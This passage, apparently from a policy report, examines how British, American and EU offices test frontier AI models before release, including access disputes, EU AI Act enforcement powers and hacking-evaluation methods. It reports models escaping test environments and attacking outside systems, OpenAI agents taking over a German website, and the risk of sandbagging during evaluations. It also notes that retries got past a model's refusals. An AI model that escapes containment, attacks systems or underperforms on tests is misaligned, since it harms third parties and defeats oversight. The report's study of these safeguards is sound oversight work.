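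British government sources make broader claims with less detail. According to a departmental annual report cited in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, in areas such as hacking tasks and the behaviour of AI agents, and to make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The factsheet does not quantify the improvement or name any company that changed a release decision. It supports the companies' accounts, but the government is not neutral about the success of its own institute.

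The companies aren't neutral either, because each benefits from looking cooperative. Still, they admitted to embarrassing flaws, and CAISI and AISI both directed readers to the companies' accounts. Selection bias is a bigger problem, because companies are more likely to publicize the warnings they acted on than the ones they ignored. The public evidence therefore shows that voluntary testing can lead to fixes, but not how often it does.

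### Has a government test ever delayed a release?

Outsiders cannot tell whether an office's findings delayed a launch, because launch dates slip for many reasons, a company need not say which one applied, and confidentiality limits what the office can say. Counting delays would also be a poor measure of success, because the best outcome for everyone is that the developer fixes any problem the office finds in time to launch as planned.

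The closest public evidence comes from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive covering Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them. About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Hadas Gold's CNN report *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* says that OpenAI agreed, and cites a source who said the company and the administration considered the model about as capable as Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

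The government narrowed a release because of what a model could do. The reports do not link its request to any particular test result. OpenAI's executives said at the time that the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not exist yet, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* concluded that cooperation during this period did not seem "all that voluntary".

The administration rejects that description. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, and that sources disputed the word "voluntary".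 Some evidence supports the administration. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation.

If American developers cooperate partly because Washington can restrict their exports, the US experience is weaker evidence of what an office can achieve through goodwill alone. Britain has no comparable power over a company in San Francisco.

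### Seventeen days without British access

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting AISI test it first. Mythos 5.1 can do sensitive research in cybersecurity and biology that Fable 5.1 blocks for ordinary users. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that both run on the same underlying model. AISI could presumably study Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only with the protections switched on. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and others.

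A likely reason is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, as Politico reported on 24 September. A British official confirmed the story the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

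The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait was longer for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had already held the model back by 10 September. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to.

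The American request had some logic. A model that is very good at hacking can find holes in government networks, and a government would want to close its own holes before anyone else, even an ally, gets the model. Each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model also adds to the risk of theft. These are reasons for the US to go first when a model has unusual hacking abilities, but they are weaker reasons for making Britain wait to test a model's biological safeguards, because the US cannot fix flaws in those safeguards by patching its own networks.

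The effect on AISI depends on whether it can test at the same time as the US government. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners in 30 days and the US government uses the whole period. If AISI tests at the same time, it also has 30 days, and the developer can use both sets of findings. If AISI has to wait, it starts on the day the partners receive the model. It can still find problems but, as Ticong points out, too late for the company to change the safeguards before launch. The US also loses from the delay, because British testing has helped its own consumers. In 2025, British testers found flaws in American products, and the companies then fixed them for their American customers.

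Washington reversed its request in less than three weeks, faster than any parliament could have passed a law, which is a point in favour of voluntary cooperation. But AISI had no formal way to challenge either the request or the reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and want it to do more work that does not depend on such access, such as supporting British testing firms and research on verification.

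A British law requiring access would not fully solve this problem. It could bind companies that sell AI in Britain, but Britain might order an American developer to share a model that the US forbids it to export. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which was behind the September request, also had a part in designing the American testing system. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create the classified hacking test and a voluntary framework for using it, in consultation with the director and others.

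Under the framework in the White House order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for the 30-day period. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. A separate part of the order sets up a clearinghouse, now called GOLD EAGLE, where government and industry coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

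According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary scheme of this kind could leave gaps if a major developer refuses to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risk. Companies that take part get closer cooperation with security agencies but may face probing questions about their training data and their own test results.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). But an official confirmed that the tests concern hacking ability and that participation is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

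The review applies only to "closed" models, whose developers keep control of them, according to leaked details in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), which cites Axios. This is odd from a safety point of view, since a developer can withdraw a closed model if it proves dangerous but cannot recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded. CAISI can test open models once they are public, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for a classified American test. But American developers of open models might, and the government has given no public reason for leaving them out.

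More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Ashley Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It asked for the text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the programme's legal authority. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would be useful for only a matter of weeks, because new models were already going through the review. Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

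The White House science office's first response came quickly, but nearly everything in its 132 pages was blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported. It did supply an index describing the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises.

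| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Government's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, and privileged government deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged government deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same information law, and confidential business information |

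This short index shows that the government was clearing partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework that was supposed to govern the process. It also supports part of what CNBC's sources said, namely that the government was telling companies which partners could have a model before release. Protect Democracy goes further and says that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products at all. The index doesn't establish that, because approving early customers gives the government considerable influence but is different from approving a public launch.

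The government pointed to the draft executive order when it had to identify a record setting out its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no record described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

### The security case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to hide some of this. A hostile state that knew which hacking tasks were in the classified test and what score counted as dangerous would learn something about American weaknesses and the methods that worry American agencies. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to stay below the threshold. Naming the trusted partners would show thieves which companies to attack to steal an unreleased model. The government also says it drew up the list of partners from confidential customer lists, which companies might stop providing if they expected them to be made public.

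The White House has also defended withholding unclassified material. According to TechRadar, an official told reporters that the government will not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. This is harder to accept as a general rule, because the rules for a test can be public while its questions stay secret. The White House itself published some of the rules in the executive order, such as the 30-day limit and the role of the NSA's director. Yet it said in its October letter that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

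Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret terms and criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that greater openness could prevent. The trusted-partner list is the obvious place for favouritism, because early access to a powerful model helps a company secure its systems before its competitors can, and there are no public criteria for who qualifies. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs. A rejected hospital or power company could then see whether officials had treated it fairly. NIST could publish the criteria without naming the organisations on the list.

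The offices' earlier reports offer a model for publishing results. In December 2024 the American and British offices jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and then published an overview and a technical report, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The accounts from 2025 took a similar approach, describing flaws in general terms after the companies had dealt with them. An office could also publish each year how many serious flaws it had reported, how many the developers had fixed before launch and how many remained. These figures would not help attackers, and the public would learn much of what it cannot now find out about voluntary testing.

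## What changes when the office has legal powers?

Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, which the British and American offices have to request. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the AI Act still leaves most of the testing to the developer. The office first checks what the developer has done, and tests the model itself only if it still cannot judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

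### The developer tests first

*Article 55* of the AI Act gives extra duties to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The company must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", attack it to look for weaknesses, and document those attacks. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the machines that hold it from intruders.

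Systemic risk means large-scale harm that stems from the abilities of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples, including chemical and biological incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system.

Article 55 itself does not require developers to use an outside tester, so the conflict of interest in company testing remains unless someone else checks the work. A developer that follows neither the code of practice nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

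These duties began in August 2025, a year before the office could enforce them. Models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office may therefore have to wait another eight months before it can enforce the duties on an older model that millions of people still use.

### From a letter to a fine

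The European Commission publishes the current text of the enforcement rules article by article. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 corrective measures and Article 101 fines.

A request for information can cover the documents the Act requires a developer to keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify exactly what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending it, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can send another, and the company faces a fine if it fails to answer that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

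The office can evaluate a model itself in two situations, in each case after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member states:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the developer complies with the Act.
- It needs to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category.

The first trigger gives developers a reason to be candid, since the office has less reason to evaluate a model if its developer has answered every question fully. Under the second trigger, the office could evaluate a model it thought might, for example, help people attack power grids, even if the developer had done so.

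Article 92 of the EU AI Act says the AI Office may investigate "in particular" after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, the body of independent experts that advises the office. An alert is therefore one good reason to investigate, but the office can act without it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the second trigger too narrowly when it lists only a qualified alert.

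Article 93 then allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure. It can tell a developer to meet the basic documentation and representation duties in Articles 53 and 54. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the office's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Or it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The power to order compliance does not mention Article 55, so the Commission seems to have no direct way of telling a developer to test more thoroughly. It could fine the developer for breaking Article 55, or evaluate the model itself and order the company to fix what it finds. The second option only works if the office is good at testing. Strangely, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, while the stronger power to withdraw a model has only the general condition that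 a measure be "necessary and appropriate".

Many cases may end before the Commission issues any order. If the developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

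The Commission can fine a company that, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure, or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Before it decides, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

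### How far access goes

The AI Act mentions access through an API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, settles much of what that wording left open to dispute.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission must specify in its decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can ask for source code, the model's weights and access to the computers that run the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while testers are using it. Access can include, but isn't limited to, everything the developer's own employees can use.

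The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights just to check a summary of the training data. But for a serious investigation of hacking or deception, the rules allow much deeper access than outside testers normally get.

An example of why depth matters comes from *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a submission by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its method was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately performed badly without the testers noticing. Uuk argues that testers needed to see the model's internal reasoning to catch this.

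Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of a model without its safeguards, but Article 2 does not mention such versions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given government testers models with safeguards removed, so they evidently have these versions. The Commission can probably demand them as part of what employees can use.

The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's testing, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could see the tests as they ran and adjust the model's behaviour before they finished.

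Another provision lets the Commission set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. An agent's hacking attempt can take thousands of steps, so without a minimum, a developer could technically comply while providing a connection too slow to complete a test.

The regulation sets no standard deadline for giving access and no minimum length for an evaluation. Each decision sets its own time limit, and a developer can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline. Uuk had asked for evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk, and for a right to extend them, but the final text lets the Commission decide the length. Developers are unlikely to avoid a fine by stalling, because the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose one, and each formal request restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

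Article 5 of the regulation covers formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. The Commission can ask questions or evaluate a model without opening proceedings. It can also order interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. This requires both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the company appears on first examination to have broken the law.

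Uuk called limiting interim measures to the period before proceedings open arbitrary, since a danger could be discovered halfway through a long investigation. The final regulation keeps that limit. It isn't clear what the Commission would do if a model under formal investigation began to look much more dangerous, though it could still use Article 93 to ask the developer to withdraw the model.

### One model through the whole sequence

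Suppose an American company with a turnover of €10 billion releases a model in the EU and reports that the model is poor at hacking. Two months later, a university team gets it to break into test networks far more often than the company said it could. The AI Office decides to act.

| Week | What happens | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Commission asks for the company's test results, prompts and logs within three weeks | Article 91 |
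| 3 | The company sends its scores but no logs, so the office cannot tell how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities | Article 91 |
| 5 | The office consults the AI Board, and the Commission demands the weights and a version without refusals, with logging off | Article 92 and Article 2 of the regulation |
| 7 to 13 | The office's testers get into 60 of 100 test networks, compared with 15 in the company's report | Article 92 |
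| 14 | In a structured dialogue, the company offers to block hacking requests from everyone except vetted security firms | Article 93 |
| 16 | The Commission makes the promise binding and closes the matter | Article 93 |

The durations are invented, because the law sets almost none of them. Even on this fairly fast schedule, the office doesn't learn how capable the model is until about five months after its release, and the new restriction comes three weeks later. By then the company may be about to replace the model.

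If the company had sent complete logs in week 3 that showed a competent test, the office could no longer have said that it lacked information. It could still have evaluated the model under the second trigger, since the university's results pointed to a possible systemic risk.

If the company refuses access in week 5, these articles do not allow the Commission to send people to fetch the weights. It can fine the company up to €300 million (3 per cent of €10 billion), but first it has to send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can then go to court. Meanwhile, the model stays on sale unless the Commission orders interim measures or has it withdrawn.

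A company that would rather pay a fine than open its systems can therefore keep the testers out. A developer whose newest model earns billions might find a €300 million fine affordable. Losing the European market would cost it much more, so the power to have a model withdrawn probably gives the office more leverage over the largest companies than the fine does.

### What the office has done since August

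The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers began. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 31 July) that the companies' models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. One case was the Hugging Face break-in, and in another Anthropic's model gained access to three outside organisations.

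The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler found the requests less simple than their title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

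Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how companies stop people or an AI system from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions about evaluators are the most relevant here because they let the office check on private testing.

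Reports differ on how many companies had to answer safety questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who says that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv links that figure to questions about copyright, and quotes Virkkunen as saying that the safety request did not go to every developer. Euractiv's version seems more likely, since few companies make models with systemic risk.

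In September a spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI after the company's agents took over a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Article 55 worked as intended, at least in that the company told the office what had happened.

In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies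 had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after its powers began, the office had not opened an Article 92 evaluation of either company, though their models had caused the most alarm.

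Formal proceedings would not necessarily prove that the AI Office can evaluate a frontier model. The Commission can fine a company for poor risk assessment based on documents and incident reports, without the office running a test. The first big case under the Act may well depend on how two companies contained their models, which would not prove the office's ability either.

Christoph suggests that the nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they persuaded platforms to take the law seriously. If the AI cases open this winter, the Commission will have moved at a similar pace with a much smaller team.

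Some campaigners want the EU to move faster. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, The Future Society and two other organisations urged it to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing use and test results.

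### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and both of the summer's incidents happened during testing. Lawyers have therefore argued that the Act does not apply to the incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the investigation as a test of whether it does.

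The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Both arguments rest on the Act's definition, which determines which models it covers, and on Article 55, which sets out what developers of covered models must do. If the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe, it is difficult to see why testing it in-house would suspend the developer's duties. If it was still a prototype, the case for the exemption looks much stronger. A court might have to decide, and the answer will affect far more than these two companies, because some of the most serious dangers from a model arise before its release.

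### What legal power gains and what it costs

The October requests are the best evidence so far that legal powers add something. The AI Office found the information that companies had shared voluntarily inadequate and was able to require more. An office without legal powers could only have asked again. The Commission was still assessing the compulsory answers in December, so it is too early to say whether they were any better.

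Legal access is also harder to cut off than voluntary access. The companies that kept AISI waiting at the White House's request would have to give the AI Office access to any model they sold in Europe, whatever Washington preferred. An American export ban could still leave a company unable to obey both governments. The Commission can also respond to an alarming result by demanding that the developer change or withdraw the model.

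One drawback of legal powers is that they slow the work. It is hard to imagine AISI and OpenAI doing their quick rounds of attack and repair through formal requests with legal bases and deadlines. The rule on logging could also delay repairs. It protects the test, but a developer that cannot see how the testers got past a safeguard cannot fix it until the office explains. When a safeguard needs fixing quickly, the office might do better to leave the logs on.

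Companies may also become more guarded. Wilson Sonsini advises its clients to set up legal review, accuracy checks and clear responsibility for replies to the AI Office, because an incomplete or inaccurate answer can itself lead to a fine. Under such a process, an engineer who might have told a government tester "we're worried about this part" will probably check with a lawyer first. There is little direct evidence yet that developers have become less open since August, and the voluntary documents that the office found insufficient suggest they were not very open before.

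The AI Office seems to understand this risk. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal technical talks with developers, and expects them to continue now that it has formal powers. According to Christoph, the Commission also says it will place more trust in companies that have signed the code of practice and will probably send more requests to those that have not. So the office still relies on cooperation for everyday work, but a company that refuses to cooperate knows the office may use its formal powers.

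Legal powers do not necessarily make an office more open, and outsiders may learn little from an EU evaluation. The implementing regulation has detailed rules for protecting business secrets but does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. Commenting on the draft, Uuk recommended redacted summaries, but the final text did not adopt the idea.

The most serious weakness is timing. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but a company can release a model in the United States first and sell it in Europe later, or offer it to a few chosen partners outside the EU, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported in May that Commission officials were going to San Francisco to learn more about the model and ask for EU access. The powers that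 took effect in August might not have removed the need for these talks, because a model that is not on the EU market is largely outside the scope of Article 92.

The interim measures partly address this, since the Commission can use them to keep a model from being made available. But it would need evidence of an apparent breach of the Act by the developer, which is hard to gather about a model the office has never tested. Incident reports, the office's whistleblower tool and results from testers in other countries might provide some.

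The AI Office therefore has to ask for access to test a model before release, much as AISI does. But it is in a stronger position, because a developer that plans to sell in Europe knows the office may be able to demand access to the same model after launch, when a serious flaw would cost far more to fix.

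## How does a government office test a frontier model?

Once an office has a model, its testers must turn a general worry, such as that the model is dangerously good at hacking, into a result that a developer or a minister can act on. Hacking is the easiest risk to follow through every stage of testing, because AISI and CAISI published detailed results on it throughout 2026. One of the fullest accounts is AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a model Anthropic announced in April.

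### Turning a risk into tasks

Testers start with a risk model, a scenario for how an AI could contribute to harm. For example, a criminal might get into a company's network and then leave the AI to find and steal valuable data. The AI Security Institute uses risk models to decide what to test and how. If the scenario involves a beginner with bad intentions, the test prompts should read as though a beginner wrote them. The institute also wants to define capability thresholds (levels of ability that should trigger action) and decide in advance which test results would count as crossing them.

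Politicians also influence what an office tests. CAISI says the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, which helps explain why its public reports are so often about them.

"Hacking ability" is too vague to measure. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they begin, and to state what they are leaving out. AISI uses short tasks to test single skills, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, and long simulated attacks to test whether a model can plan and keep going by itself.

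The short tasks are "capture the flag" problems, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Software can mark them because the model either finds the string or doesn't. AISI has 96 of these tasks and uses 70 for comparisons with older models. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level, meaning they typically need someone with at least ten years' experience.

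AISI's best-known long test is The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Biology is harder to test because nobody can safely ask a model to help make a weapon and see whether the weapon works. Testers use harmless substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems, and ask specialists whether success on them indicates the dangerous ability. A second language model often marks the written answers using a scheme that experts wrote, and the testers compare its marks with human ones. The International Network's guide warns that automatic marking can tempt evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score instead of what they set out to measure.

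### Choosing a baseline

A model's score means little without something to compare it with. The AI Security Institute reports that human experts, most of whom had PhDs, scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology on its question sets. A model that scored 45 per cent in biology would have done better than the experts, but would look mediocre to anyone who didn't know their score.

To test hacking ability, AISI rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and estimated the times for the rest, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when AISI limited how much computing the model could use.

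A cheaper baseline is to compare a new model with older ones. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These comparisons show that a model is more capable than its predecessors, but not whether any of them is dangerous.

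Time horizons also can't be measured accurately once a model can complete even the longest tasks in the test. AISI has only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can say that the model's time horizon is long but has no tasks long enough to measure it.

### Bringing out the model's ability

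The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They vary the prompts and settings, give the model tools and sometimes train it further. They also wrap it in software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and keep notes. Elicitation can overstate the model's ability if testers refine their methods on the same tasks they later score, so the AI Security Institute keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks.

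Testers also have to deal with refusals. In the cyber exercise that led to its incident report, the AI Security Institute had the developers' filters switched off and gave the models internet access, which a capable human attacker would have. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro needed less preparation. When it refused a task, testers got it to comply by trying again a few times.

Scores in 2026 may have depended most on how long testers let a model work. Testers measure this in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and usually set a limit to control costs. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reported that models failed about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens but solved them with a limit of 50 million.

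AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5 per cent with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each adds a little over five points in this example, and the next five would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt with the 50-million limit costs only about $10 on average, but an office has to pay for many attempts at many tasks on every model.

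The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the time horizon of the best models rises from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon is about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A minister who saw only the low-limit results would underestimate both what the models can do now and how fast they are improving.

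More computing improves scores on some tests much more than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, running each task five times under each set of conditions. Raising the computing limits above those usually published improved scores by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. Scores on the medical test HealthBench rose by only 0.3 points. According to AISI, extra time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

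In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the gain from 8 points to 15. This feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but much less so for a difficult question in medicine or history.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-term trend so that it can compare new models fairly with older ones. For The Last Ones, it allows 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so its score is a lower bound on its ability. AISI wants evaluators to publish a curve showing performance at each token limit, which would let readers see whether a model had stopped improving before it reached the limit.

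### How certain is a score?

Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, a score of 30 per cent. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points. A rough 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 16 to 44 per cent. The testers would need four times as many tasks to halve the width of the interval.

The testers could also run the same 40 tasks again, but whether that helps depends on what they want to measure. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises its AI 800-3 document on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular tasks in a test from its accuracy on all tasks of that kind. The interval of 16 to 44 per cent is for the second. Running each task many times can give a much narrower interval for accuracy on these 40 tasks, but it can't show whether the testers happened to choose easy ones.

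Repeated attempts also matter because attackers can keep trying. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so it has about a 40 per cent chance of getting in at least once. At $10 an attempt, an attacker would spend $200 on average for each success. A score of 5 per cent should therefore not reassure a minister if an attacker can pay for repeated attempts.

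This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. An average of 5 per cent across 20 tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 19. Ten attempts at each task would then still give a score of 5 per cent. Testers therefore need to report the results for each task as well as the average.

Testing offices also need to explain how they count successes. AISI often reports the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. By this measure, a model given ten attempts per task can look far better than an equally good model given only one.

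### How far behind are open-weight models?

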